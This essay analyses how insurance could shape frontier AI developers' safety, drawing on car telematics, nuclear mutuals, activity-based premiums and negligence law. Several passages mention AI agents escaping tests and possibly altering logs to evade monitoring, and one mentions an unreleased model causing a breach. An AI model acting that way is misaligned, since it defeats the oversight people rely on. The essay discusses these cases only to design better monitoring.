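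Warnings may matter as much as prices. Jin studied a ride-hailing company that insured its own drivers and found that they held their phones at the wheel just as often after changes in state rules reduced their cover. A single text message to heavy phone users cut their phone use by a third on the first day and by a lasting 15 percent. The message also carried a small threat, because it mentioned possible suspension after passenger complaints. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* reports a randomised trial with a large insurer's customers, in which neither weekly feedback nor a delayed payment worked alone, but the two together reduced phone use by 15 percent. An insurer that notices a developer's safeguards have stopped running might do more good by warning the developer the same day than by adjusting next year's premium.

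Most drivers refuse monitoring. At the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed it. They estimate that the average driver would need $93 to make up for the nuisance and the loss of privacy. The insurer could not charge refusers much more, because they would have gone to a cheaper rival. This weakens Weil's argument that careful developers will open their records and so force others to do the same. A frontier developer could also avoid monitoring by insuring itself. Ben-Shahar (2023) blames regulators and consumer advocates for part of the resistance to tracking in cars and thinks this resistance leads to more deaths, but drivers who turn down a voluntary discount are choosing for themselves.

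### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear insurers rely on people more than on sensors. American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects plants and imposes surcharges, covers harm to outsiders. A separate company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), pays for damage to the plants and for electricity they cannot generate. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Power companies founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the plant's owner had $300 million of property insurance for a cleanup that cost about $1 billion.

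NEIL takes account of ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the same accident. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other companies' plants. The team watches the operators at work and grades the plant from 1 to 5, and a poor grade can raise the plant's premium. The companies also have a financial reason to care about each other's grades, because they share liability for large accidents. If an accident does more harm than the plant's $500 million of liability insurance can cover, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor.

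American nuclear plants became much safer. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it usually had none. But the federal regulator also rewrote its rules after Three Mile Island, demanded better training and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Later, about half the reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that earned money only when the plant ran. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate after these sales and improved on some measures. Every plant got the new rules, the peer reviews and the mutual at roughly the same time, so there is no comparison group like the one Illinois provided for Michigan's fuel tanks.

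Individual cases suggest that peer review works best when a regulator backs it. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and senior executives left.

Inspection can also fail altogether. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years, while government, insurance and industry inspectors all had access to the plant.

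American Nuclear Insurers' ratings broadly agree with the regulator's, which suggests that the insurer's engineers can recognise a badly run plant. The agreement doesn't show that they made any plant safer, and some of it may exist because insurers read the regulator's reports. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout expects insurers of frontier AI to model risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter rules, but not to replace regulation.

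### Businesses that run AI agents

Insurers could most easily copy telematics for businesses that use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending payments or changing records. The agents' software already produces most of the data that monitoring would need.

| Data | What an insurer could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | What the agent did, and when | Some harm comes to light only months later |
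| Override rate | How often staff reverse the agent's decisions | A fall may mean a better agent, or staff who have stopped checking |
| Error reports | Which mistakes people noticed | A business that looks harder reports more |
| Uptime of safeguards | How long filters and approval steps were running | Even 99.9 percent allows almost nine hours a year without them |

If a pharmacy chain's agent handled 100,000 repeat prescriptions a month and got one in a thousand wrong, it would make about 100 errors a month, or roughly 23 a week. If an update to the model doubled the rate, the insurer would see roughly 47 errors in a week, a large enough increase for it to call the pharmacy before many patients took the wrong pills. After a few years, the insurer could also check which signals had come before claims, as Progressive did with hard braking.

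The discount would have to depend on data from the whole policy period. Otherwise, a pharmacy could earn a permanent discount in its first six months and then send its checkers back to the shop floor, much as drivers relaxed once the device was gone. AIUC uses periodic audits to check that clients still meet its standard, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. An audit can find a safeguard that is missing that day but may overlook one that staff switch off every weekend.

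### Developers' training and internal use

Frontier developers also sell agents, and an insurer could monitor those products in the same way. But much of the danger arises while a developer is training a model, testing it or using it for its own research, and no insurer receives live data from that work.

Such a feed need not reveal the model's secrets. It could report the share of internal agents with monitoring switched on, the number of alerts and how long staff took to deal with them. It would be harder to make sure the feed covered everything. A feed from OpenAI's monitoring system before the Hugging Face breach would have shown no problems, because it would have left out the tests that went wrong. If the insurer had also received a figure for all the computing power in use, it could have compared that with the amount being monitored and asked what the unmonitored chips were doing.

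Someone would still have to interpret the monitoring results. OpenAI's own leaders missed the significance of the early warnings, and an insurer receiving thousands of alerts could easily do the same. The insurer would also have nothing like the crash records that car insurers use to interpret telematics data. It therefore could not tell from past disasters whether 40 blocked actions a week meant that safeguards were working well or that a model was trying to escape its controls.

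People on site could help insurers monitor developers continuously. The six METR staff working inside Anthropic are probably the closest thing frontier AI has to the government inspectors stationed at nuclear plants. But they don't work for an insurer, and Anthropic chose to let them in.

### What outside scans can and cannot find

Cyber insurers monitor customers from outside, using software that searches the internet for a customer's servers and looks for out-of-date programs, open remote-login pages and leaked passwords. When a new flaw appears, the insurer can scan all its customers within days and tell the vulnerable ones to fix it. Coalition, a cyber insurer, reported that in 2023 customers with one type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Companies that leave old equipment exposed may be careless in other ways, so the firewalls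 may not have caused all of that difference, but the insurer can still use them to identify riskier customers.

A scan of a frontier developer could find an exposed server, and daily automated tests could try to get around the safeguards on its public models. Both would be cheap and worth doing, but neither would reveal an unreleased model or an employee copying weights inside the company's network.

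Sensors inside the company would be open to tampering. Jin and Vasserman had to exclude some drivers who kept the device plugged in long enough to finish the programme but never drove. A developer could similarly connect only its best-behaved systems and run riskier work on rented chips. An AI agent that breaks out of a test might also be able to alter the log. Sending each entry immediately to a computer whose records neither the developer's staff nor its agents can edit would make tampering harder, though it would not help with unconnected systems.

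An auditor could protect a developer's trade secrets by running the insurer's calculation on the developer's own computers and sending out only the result. An insurer also profits more from monitoring if its rivals can't see the data. Jin and Vasserman estimate that forcing an insurer to share driving data with its rivals would reduce monitoring, because the insurer would have less reason to pay customers for the data.

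Developers have better grounds to worry about lawsuits. Bailey's *Your Car Is Watching You* reports legal experts' warnings that driving data can be used against drivers in court. If a developer's log showed 300 unanswered alerts in the month before an accident, a victim's lawyer could use it to argue negligence, and the insurer could use it to dispute the claim. The developer might therefore record fewer alerts, much as some lawyers now discourage written reports after a cyberattack.

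The law could protect some safety data from disclosure. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold INPO reports that the industry had given it voluntarily, because publication might have stopped companies from sharing them. That ruling concerned requests from the public, and a victim suing a developer would have a stronger claim to see the evidence. A law that kept all monitoring data out of court would encourage honest records, but it would make careless developers harder to sue. It might be better to protect the reports written for the insurer and leave the underlying logs available to victims.

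### A mutual for frontier developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose that frontier developers insure each other through a mutual. It would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that ordinary lawsuits are too slow and usually end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work for AIUC, which Kvist and Dattani co-founded, so they have a commercial interest in AI insurance.

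In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to an old precedent for this idea, the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 as a fire-insurance mutual. It spread knowledge of fire prevention and encouraged people to build in brick. It also lost some customers over its rules. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front because the trees got in firefighters' way, and owners who liked their trees helped start a rival insurer.

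A mutual could solve the problem that a shared premium creates. If five similar developers split their losses equally, one that ran the $6 million evaluation programme alone would cut its losses by $10 million but keep only $2 million of that saving, so each would prefer not to run it. If all five ran it, each would spend $6 million and save $10 million, so they would vote for a rule requiring the programme if they could check that everyone followed it. If the mutual also charged careless members more, each would have a reason to go beyond the rule.

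Developers are unlikely to form a mutual insurer on their own, since they can already insure themselves. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make them share liability for one another's disasters. This would give each developer a reason to monitor its rivals and perhaps to set up a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms have. Trout has suggested a law that requires developers to insure against catastrophes and does not let them use their own captive insurers to meet the requirement.

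*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a different use for an industry pool. The pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, with private insurance beneath it and federal reinsurance for catastrophes. It would generate enough claims to learn from, but its members would have less reason to prevent the worst accidents, because the government would pay for them.

### Collusion, secrets and shared disasters

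A mutual would bring competitors together to discuss one another's products. They could agree to delay a dangerous model, which might be good for safety, or to delay releases to charge more. American antitrust law exempts much of the business of insurance where states regulate it, but the exemption does not protect boycotts, and a court might not treat an agreement about release dates as insurance. If the law required cover and only the mutual sold it, the members could also keep out a new company by refusing to insure it.

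Members of a mutual may be more likely to collude by reviewing each other leniently than by fixing prices. A developer that expects its rivals to review it next spring has a reason to go easy on them this autumn. Members have less reason to be lenient about harm the mutual would cover, because their own money would pay for it. This does little to prevent leniency about harm beyond the mutual's coverage limit, where the members might all prefer a weaker and cheaper standard.

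Nuclear engineers can visit each other's plants fairly freely because a plant in Ohio doesn't compete for customers with one in Arizona. AI developers, however, compete over the training methods that a reviewer would need to understand. Large law firms also compete, but a review of how a firm checks for conflicts of interest reveals little that would help a rival. A developers' mutual would probably need to employ permanent reviewers, bar them from working for a member soon after they leave, and give members only the reviewers' conclusions. This would protect members' secrets but lose some of the expertise that makes peer review attractive.

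The members could also all suffer losses at once. Mutuals of shipowners insure most of the world's ocean-going fleet against claims by outsiders, and many of those ships rarely sink at the same time. A developers' mutual might have only five members, all using similar chips and training methods, and one new attack could get past all their safeguards. Even if only one member caused a disaster, the public reaction could cut every member's revenue just as the mutual asked them for more money. Reactor owners, by contrast, could probably still sell electricity after an accident at someone else's reactor.

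Money from outside investors could help because they would not go bankrupt along with the AI industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest in normal years and lose their investment if a defined disaster happens. But each dollar they put up is a dollar the members no longer stand to lose. The bonds would therefore preserve the developers' incentive to be careful only if their price depended on how safely the developers behaved, and the investors would need someone to assess that behavior.

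## Do premiums reflect how widely and how fast a developer deploys?

Insurers struggle to judge how carefully a developer works, but they could more easily measure how much it deploys. The amount matters even for careful developers, because one that tests every model properly will still cause more accidental harm, on average, with six releases a year than with two.

### Too much of a careful activity

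Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two rules have different effects on how much of a risky activity people do. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing to a pedestrian he hits anyway, so he may drive even when the trip is worth little to him. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm he expects it to do.

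Shavell later gave figures that fit an activity such as walking a dog that might bite. Each walk requires care that costs 3, such as keeping the dog on a leash, and still causes expected harm of 10.

| Walks | Benefit to the owner | Benefit minus care | Benefit minus care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 37 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 54 | **34** |
| 3 | 69 | **60** | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 59 | 19 |

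An owner who pays for every bite stops after two walks, which is best for society. Under negligence, an owner who uses the leash takes a third walk because it brings 9 of extra benefit for 3 of care, while other people bear the 10 of expected harm it adds.

In Shavell's notation, z is the number of times someone does the activity and b(z) is the benefit they get from it. z is best when the benefit of doing the activity once more, b′(z), equals x* + p(x*)h, the cost of proper care plus the expected harm that remains. Under negligence, people continue until b′(z) = x*, so they leave out the remaining harm and do the activity too often. This excess does the most damage when an activity remains dangerous however carefully people do it.

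Under negligence, a careful taxi firm isn't liable for the accidents it still causes, so its fares leave out the harm to pedestrians and people take too many taxis. An AI developer's prices could similarly leave out the harm its models do to outsiders, and customers would use the models too much.

Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligence, but they would have to know how many walks the owner took and what each was worth to the owner. A developer's releases are easier to count, although a judge would still struggle to decide whether an additional release was worthwhile.

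Strict liability avoids that question, but courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) criticises the second requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. That requirement might let a developer escape strict liability simply because so many people use its models.

### How insurance changes the price of activity

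A developer with full cover pays a premium instead of paying for harm, so the cost of deploying more widely or faster depends on how the insurer calculates that premium. Insurers usually multiply a rate by an exposure base, a proxy for how much risk the customer creates. In workers' compensation, the base is payroll. At a rate of $2 per $100 of payroll, a bakery that raises its payroll from $500,000 to $1 million pays a premium of $20,000 instead of $10,000.

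Suppose the dog owner is strictly liable and buys full cover. If the insurer charges 10 per walk, the owner still takes only two walks. If it charges a flat yearly premium but can enforce a leash rule, the owner takes three, as under negligence. If it charges a flat premium and cannot check leash use, the owner stops using the leash and takes four. Full cover at a flat premium can therefore remove strict liability's advantage over negligence.

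If courts applied negligence perfectly, a careful developer would face no claims, and its insurer would have no reason to charge for another release. But courts make mistakes and developers have lapses, so each release probably adds to expected claims. A premium that rose with each release would make the developer pay for part of the harm.

### Insurance by the mile

Economists have studied exposure bases most closely in car insurance. In *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* (1968), Vickrey complained that drivers experience their premium as a fixed cost of owning a car. Once they have paid it, another trip costs them almost nothing in insurance. He also pointed out that insurers can observe what trips people make much more easily than whether they drive absent-mindedly.

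Edlin (2002), in *Per-Mile Premiums for Auto Insurance*, found that insurers' discounts for low mileage were very small. State Farm typically took 15 percent off for customers who expected to drive less than 7,500 miles a year, although nationally such drivers covered 72 percent fewer miles on average than others. State Farm also relied on customers' own estimates of their mileage.

Taxis and buses were an exception. Insurers charged many of them by the mile or by revenue, partly because their premiums were high. A frontier developer's premium would probably also be large enough to justify measuring its activity.

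Edlin estimated that charging all American drivers for insurance by the mile would reduce driving by 9.2 to 9.5 percent and insured accident costs by $14 billion to $17 billion a year. For Massachusetts, Ferreira and Minikel (2012) estimated a reduction in driving of 5.0 to 9.5 percent. Both estimates come from simulations, and Edlin warned that his relied on highly uncertain estimates of how people respond when driving costs more.

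Trials have found smaller effects. Buxbaum (2006), in *Mileage-Based User Fee Demonstration Project*, describes an experiment with 130 Minnesota households. About 100 were to receive a sum of money and a randomly chosen price of 5 to 25 cents a mile, and could keep what they did not spend. Cars covered 4.4 percent fewer miles a day during the priced periods. But the gap appeared in summer and almost vanished in winter, and higher prices did not consistently lead to less driving. The sample was small, and the researchers lost some data. Some households also moved trips to a second car that the experiment did not charge for.

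In a Texas trial with the insurer Progressive, volunteers who could earn money by driving less cut their mileage by an average of 5 percent, according to *North Central Texas Pay-As-You-Drive Insurance Pilot Program* (2009). People who already planned to drive less had the most reason to volunteer, so the payments may not have caused all of the reduction.

*Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance* (Berry, Gillingham and Levinsohn, 2019), a preliminary draft, studies customers of Metromile, a car insurer that typically charged $29 a month plus 6 cents a mile. It attracted people who already drove less than average. Some customers had tried its tracking device while they still had ordinary insurance, and they did not appear to drive less after switching to Metromile. They may have already cut back when they installed the device, or early customers may have been unusual.

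Charging by the mile probably reduces driving a little, but the trials don't establish a 9 percent drop. It at least stops people who seldom drive from subsidizing people who drive a lot.

Edlin also explained why insurers had been slow to offer per-mile premiums. Checking mileage costs money, and an insurer gets only part of the benefit. When one driver stays at home, drivers covered by other insurers avoid collisions too. Edlin put the gain to a single insurer and its customers at $31 a year per vehicle, compared with at least $58 for society if every insurer switched. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2005), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, estimated that an additional typical driver in California raises other drivers' insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year.

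AI developers may also increase one another's risks. If one developer's rapid releases push a rival to cut its testing short, the rival's insurer pays for the resulting accidents. The first developer's premium would probably leave out this cost, even if it rose with every release.

### Two developers with the same revenue

Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year and pay an insurer 0.12 percent of revenue, or $12 million. One releases two models a year and the other releases six. Each release adds $3 million of expected harm, all of it insured. (These figures are invented.)

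| | Two releases a year | Six releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $6m | $18m |
| Premium at 0.12% of revenue | $12m | $12m |
| Premium at $3m per release | $6m | $18m |

The insurer collects enough to cover both developers, but the slower one overpays by $6 million and the faster one underpays by the same amount. If revenue stays the same, an extra release adds nothing to the premium. If the release brought in $200 million of new revenue, the premium would rise by only $240,000, or 8 percent of the harm.

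At $3 million per release, either developer would skip a minor release worth only $2 million to it. The charge would rarely stop a major new model, which probably earns far more than $3 million. That is the right result if the expected harm is $3 million, but not if the harm is much greater and the policy covers only a small part of it.

### What could an insurer count?

No single quantity measures both how many people use a model and how much damage it could do. The table roughly assesses the main candidates.

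| Exposure base | Where the insurer could get the figure | How well it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Weakly, because free and internal use bring in no money |
| Number of users | Account records | Fairly well for everyday errors, but poorly for misuse by one skilled attacker |
| Agent hours | Usage logs | Fairly well for mistakes that agents make while working alone, though a faster agent does more in an hour |
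| Training compute | Logs of chip use | Roughly, as a guide to what a model can do, but not to how many people use it |
| Number of releases | Public announcements | Partly, because each release may bring new faults, but a small update counts as much as a new generation |
| Open release of weights | Public downloads | Well for lasting risk, because the developer cannot recall the copies |

Charging by agent hour would be most like charging by mile in car insurance. If agents ran for 100 million hours a year and caused $5 million of expected claims, the insurer could charge 5 cents an hour. The developer might add that to its price, and customers would then stop using agents for tasks worth less than their full cost, including expected harm. But an hour spent formatting spreadsheets is much less dangerous than an hour spent changing a hospital's records, so the insurer would need different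 rates for different uses.

Premiums can easily miss a developer's internal use of its models. A premium based on revenue, customers or releases would not have risen when OpenAI ran the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A premium based on agent hours would have reflected the risk only if the policy also counted agents that OpenAI ran for its own research.

A developer could also shift to activity the insurer doesn't count, much as some Minnesota households switched cars. If the premium depended on sales, the developer could use a powerful model in-house to speed up research without paying more. If it depended on the number of releases, the developer could combine several changes into one release. An insurer that charged for both agent hours and training compute would miss less activity, but would need access to the developer's logs.

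Releasing a model's weights creates a different problem, because the developer cannot later reduce the use of downloaded copies. Suppose an open model will cause $2 million of expected harm a year for five years. A developer that knows it will owe the full $10 million has a reason to reconsider the release. If the insurer charges $2 million for the first year and the developer can then cancel the policy, the developer may count only a fifth of the harm when deciding whether to release the model.

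### Can crude premiums still slow developers down?

Trout argues that premiums can restrain AI companies even if insurers cannot tell how careful each one is. Insurers that look only at a company's size, sector and scale of deployment will still charge it more as its deployment grows. Premiums also turn possible future damages into a current expense, so a manager who might ignore a lawsuit ten years away still has to pay the insurance bill. Trout expects this to slow the race between developers and give the whole industry more reason to show that its technology is safe.

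The argument depends on basing the premium on the right measure of size. A charge per user makes it more expensive to offer a model to another million people. A charge on revenue does much less to discourage free access, internal use or a faster release schedule, as the example of the two developers shows.

When an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, its premiums also give the careful ones too much reason to limit their service and the careless ones too little. Suppose two developers have 100 million users each, but one causes $5 million of expected harm and the other $15 million. The insurer charges each the average, $10 million, or 10 cents per user. The careful developer then pays twice its expected harm, while the careless one pays two-thirds.

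### Yearly policies and frequent releases

Revenue can also rise long after the risk does. A developer might give a new model to 50 million people free for three months. Serious faults could appear in the first week, before those users have paid anything. If the insurer bases the premium on last year's accounts, even revenue from paying customers will not affect it until the policy is renewed.

Weil suggests borrowing a solution from workers' compensation. An employer first pays a premium based on its estimated payroll, and the insurer adjusts the bill at the end of the year to match the actual payroll. A developer could likewise estimate its agent hours. It would know the hourly rate from the start, so it would have a reason to limit those hours even though the final bill came later.

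The adjustment works only while the rate remains reasonable, and an hour of work by a new model may be riskier than an hour by the model that the insurer assessed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's 18 November release was its fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about 30 models during a one-year policy.

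Weil proposes reassessments after a frontier training run, an open release of weights, or the discovery of capabilities beyond those the insurer originally evaluated. The existing policy would continue to cover ordinary updates. The first two triggers would help here. Because a training run comes before a release, reassessing then could let the insurer act while only the developer's own staff were using the model.

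These triggers are sensible, but the insurer would have to work quickly. Four models in seven weeks is one every 12 days, so if a review took a month, two or three more could appear before the insurer finished. The policy would have to specify whether a new model was covered during the review. Automatic cover at the old price would encourage developers to release models before their premiums were adjusted. Refusing cover until the review was complete would give them a reason to wait, but it could leave victims without compensation if a developer released the model anyway.

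A developer might also struggle to change insurers mid-policy, so the insurer could use a review to overcharge the developer. The contract could reduce that problem by setting some prices in advance, such as $3 million for a model within the range already tested and $10 million for an open release. The developer could then account for the charge when planning a release.

The trigger for new capabilities is the hardest to enforce. Developers would have a reason to avoid looking for abilities that might raise their premiums, and to split a large improvement into several updates that each seem ordinary. Better tools can also make a model more capable without further training. So the insurer would need to choose the tests itself and repeat them at fixed intervals, including on models that the developer says haven't changed.

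### When deployment helps other people

A higher price for activity can also prevent useful releases. Shavell's calculation assumes that whoever does the activity gets all the benefit, but an AI developer may not. Suppose a model that helps doctors find a rare disease would earn its developer $2 million, give patients another $5 million of benefit, and cause $3 million of expected harm. Society would be $4 million better off with the model, but the developer would not release it if it had to pay a $3 million premium.

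Competition can have the opposite effect. A developer might earn $10 million from an early release, mostly by taking customers from a rival whose model was almost as good. If the benefit to society were $1 million and the expected harm were $3 million, the release would do more harm than good, but a $3 million premium would not stop it.

Weil says that if high premiums force a company to slow down or change direction, the system is working as it should. That is true only when the premium matches the harm and the developer's profit roughly matches the benefit to society. For the medical model, a government could pay the developer for the benefit to patients instead of asking the insurer to ignore the harm. The developer would then release the model, and if its premium also reflected how much care it took, it would still save money by making the model safer.

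## What if courts have not settled how careful a developer must be?

If the negligence standard were clear and courts applied it accurately, a careful developer would not need liability insurance. Danzon attributed doctors' demand for this insurance to courts' mistakes. Courts are probably even more likely to make mistakes about frontier AI, because they have had few cases in which to work out what a reasonable developer does.

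### Two kinds of mistake

A court might demand too much care by holding a doctor liable for an injury that would have cost more to prevent than the prevention was worth. The doctor is then better off taking sensible care and insuring against the occasional unfair judgment. Patients are better off too, because they would have paid for the excessive care through higher fees.

Courts can also miss negligence, and many victims never sue. If negligent doctors escape liability often enough, they may find it cheaper to buy insurance than to take proper care, which is bad for patients.

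Danzon thought missed negligence explained most of the demand for cover. Courts usually judge doctors by the customary practice of their profession, so doctors with above-average skill have little to fear from an excessive standard. If excessive standards were the main reason to insure, many of those doctors would have gone without cover, but hardly any did.

Custom is a weaker guide for AI because only a few companies train frontier models and their practices change within months. American courts can also reject an industry's custom as too lax. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner lost cargo in a storm that a working radio would have warned of, and the court found the owner at fault even though many tugs carried no radio. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, later proposed a test for negligence: a precaution should be taken if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. To apply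 this test to an AI developer's evaluation programme, a court would need probabilities that even the developer doesn't know.

### Too much care or too little

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that uncertainty about the legal standard can lead a company to take either too much care or too little, even when courts err equally in both directions.

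Suppose a developer can choose low, medium or high care. Medium care is the $6 million evaluation programme from earlier. High care costs another $4 million but reduces expected harm by only another $2 million, so medium care is best for society. The last three rows of the table show the total cost of each choice to an uninsured developer, which is the cost of care plus expected damages.

| | Low care | Medium care | High care |
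|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $0m | $6m | $10m |
| Expected harm | $20m | $10m | $8m |
| Total cost to society | $20m | **$16m** | $18m |
| Developer's cost if courts always require medium care | $20m | **$6m** | $10m |
| Developer's cost if the chance of liability is 90%, 50% or 10% | $18m | $11m | **$10.8m** |
| Developer's cost if the chance of liability is 40%, 35% or 30% | **$8m** | $9.5m | $12.4m |

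The chance of liability is the probability that the developer has to pay after an accident. In the fifth row, it falls from 90 percent to 10 percent as care rises. The developer chooses high care because spending the extra $4 million makes it much less likely to lose in court. In the last row, courts or victims miss most negligence, and care makes little difference to the chance of liability. The developer therefore chooses low care, which leaves $20 million of expected harm.

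In the notation used earlier, x is spending on care, p(x)h is expected harm and x* is the best level of care. Let k(x) be the chance of liability. The developer's expected cost is then x + k(x)p(x)h. At x*, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, but the developer saves only k(x*) of that dollar, because it might not have had to pay anyway. The same dollar also makes liability a little less likely, which saves the developer a fraction of the whole expected harm. It takes too much care if the second effect outweighs the shortfall in the first:

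−k′(x*)·p(x*)h > 1 − k(x*)

If expected harm at x* is $10 million and the chance of liability is 50 percent, the developer will overspend whenever another $1 million of care would lower that chance by more than 5 percentage points.

The incentive to overspend arises because, under negligence law, a developer that falls just short of the standard often owes damages for the entire accident, while one that just meets it owes nothing. Calfee and Craswell considered limiting damages to the harm that the missing care would have prevented. If the chances of liability at low, medium and high care are 90, 50 and 10 percent, moving from medium to high care would then save the developer $1 million in expected damages and cost it $4 million, so it would choose medium care. If the chances are 40, 35 and 30 percent, the change would not help. The developer would still choose low care, because moving to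 medium care would save $4 million and cost $6 million.

A traditional answer to missed negligence is to multiply damages, so courts that catch one case in two would double the award. Calfee and Craswell found that this rule is correct only if the award is limited to the additional harm caused by the negligence. Doubling full damages can lead developers who already take too much care to take even more. In the fifth row of the table, it would raise the developer's cost to $16 million with medium care but only to $11.6 million with high care. The developer would choose medium care if courts instead awarded 90 percent of the harm. A legislature that wanted to correct AI developers' incentives through damages would therefore first need to know whether developers were taking too much care or too little.

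### What insurance does to the courts' mistakes

Full cover at a flat premium removes both distortions, because the developer no longer pays more when it loses in court. But it also removes the reason to take care, so the developer chooses low care whatever the courts do.

A developer is more likely to buy that kind of cover where courts are lenient. If the chances of liability are 40, 35 and 30 percent, a fair flat premium is $8 million. A developer with low care would expect to pay that much in damages, so the cover removes its risk at no extra cost. If the chances are 90, 50 and 10 percent, the premium rises to $18 million. An uninsured developer with high care expects to spend only $10.8 million, so it would pay the extra $7.2 million only if it strongly disliked risk.

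Suppose the insurer observes the developer's care perfectly and sets the premium equal to the damages it expects to pay. The developer then faces the same costs as in the last two rows of the table and makes the same wrong choices as it would without insurance. Premium responsiveness is 1 because the insurer passes every dollar it saves back to the developer, but those savings come from lower judgments, not necessarily from less harm.

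This also rewards a developer for looking blameless. Suppose the developer facing lenient courts could spend $2 million on a well-documented review process that prevents no accidents. The documents would persuade judges enough to lower its chance of liability at low care from 40 percent to 10 percent, and its premium would fall by $6 million. The evaluation programme prevents $10 million of expected harm, but it costs $6 million and would lower the premium by only $4.5 million, so the developer would choose the review process.

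Danzon saw a version of this in medicine. A court can easily check whether a doctor ordered an X-ray, but not how much thought the doctor gave to the patient. Health insurers also paid for extra tests more readily than for extra time. Both encouraged doctors to order too many tests and spend too little time on each case. An AI developer could similarly run many standard evaluations that look good in court and spend too little time studying the results.

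Insurers can reduce damages through legal defence as well as safety, and it can be hard to encourage both at once. If an insurer pays only 80 percent of damages, it gains from another dollar of legal work only if that dollar cuts the award by more than $1.25. Danzon argued that malpractice policies didn't make doctors pay a deductible or a percentage of the damages partly because doctors wanted an insurer that would fight claims. Among American malpractice claims that closed between 1975 and 1978, about half ended without payment, at an average defence cost of $3,075. In many small claims, the insurer spent more on lawyers than the patient received. Danzon thought this spending could make sense only if it discouraged other people from suing.

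Some doctors' mutual insurers avoided passing on the courts' mistakes to their policyholders. One had a panel of doctors review claims and decide whether the policyholder had committed a "transgression". A doctor with one transgression paid 10 percent more for two years, and a doctor with two paid 20 percent more. A doctor with more than two would probably have lost the policy. The panel did not penalise a doctor when the insurer had settled only to compensate a badly injured patient and there was no sign of negligence.

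An AI insurer could do the same by hiring evaluators to judge each accident and raising the premium only if the developer had been careless. That would tie the developer's incentives more closely to actual safety if the evaluators could learn the facts, which would be difficult if lawyers had discouraged people from writing them down. A rival insurer might also be tempted to base premiums on court outcomes and offer a lower premium to a careless developer that tends to win its cases.

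### What courts have decided about AI

A person suing for negligence usually has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took too little care, that this caused the harm, and the amount of damages. Most of the public argument about AI safety is about whether companies take enough care, but many current cases may depend on whether the company owed a duty or caused the harm.

The best-known early case ended without a ruling on how careful a developer must be. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could decide whether the company's precautions had been adequate. Settlements like this compensate families but don't give other developers and their insurers a legal standard to follow.

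*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against OpenAI over two days in October 2026, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel. California has combined many earlier private cases into one coordinated proceeding.

The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state could win on that point by showing the claims were misleading, without the court deciding how much testing would have been enough. Iowa adds a separate count about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

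Private plaintiffs raise the question of care more directly. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of them, accuses OpenAI of negligence in suits including one over the death of a 15-year-old. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that whether the company can be held legally responsible was still undecided in a San Francisco court.

A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept that argument for crimes by users generally, developers will almost never be liable for such harm, however careful they are. Neither lawsuits nor insurance premiums will then give them much reason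 to prevent it.

Even when a developer owes a duty of care, courts must choose what to compare its model with. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. The parents say ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. A court that compared ChatGPT with a doctor would probably expect much more care than one that compared it with a medical handbook, and a developer can't know in advance which comparison a court will make.

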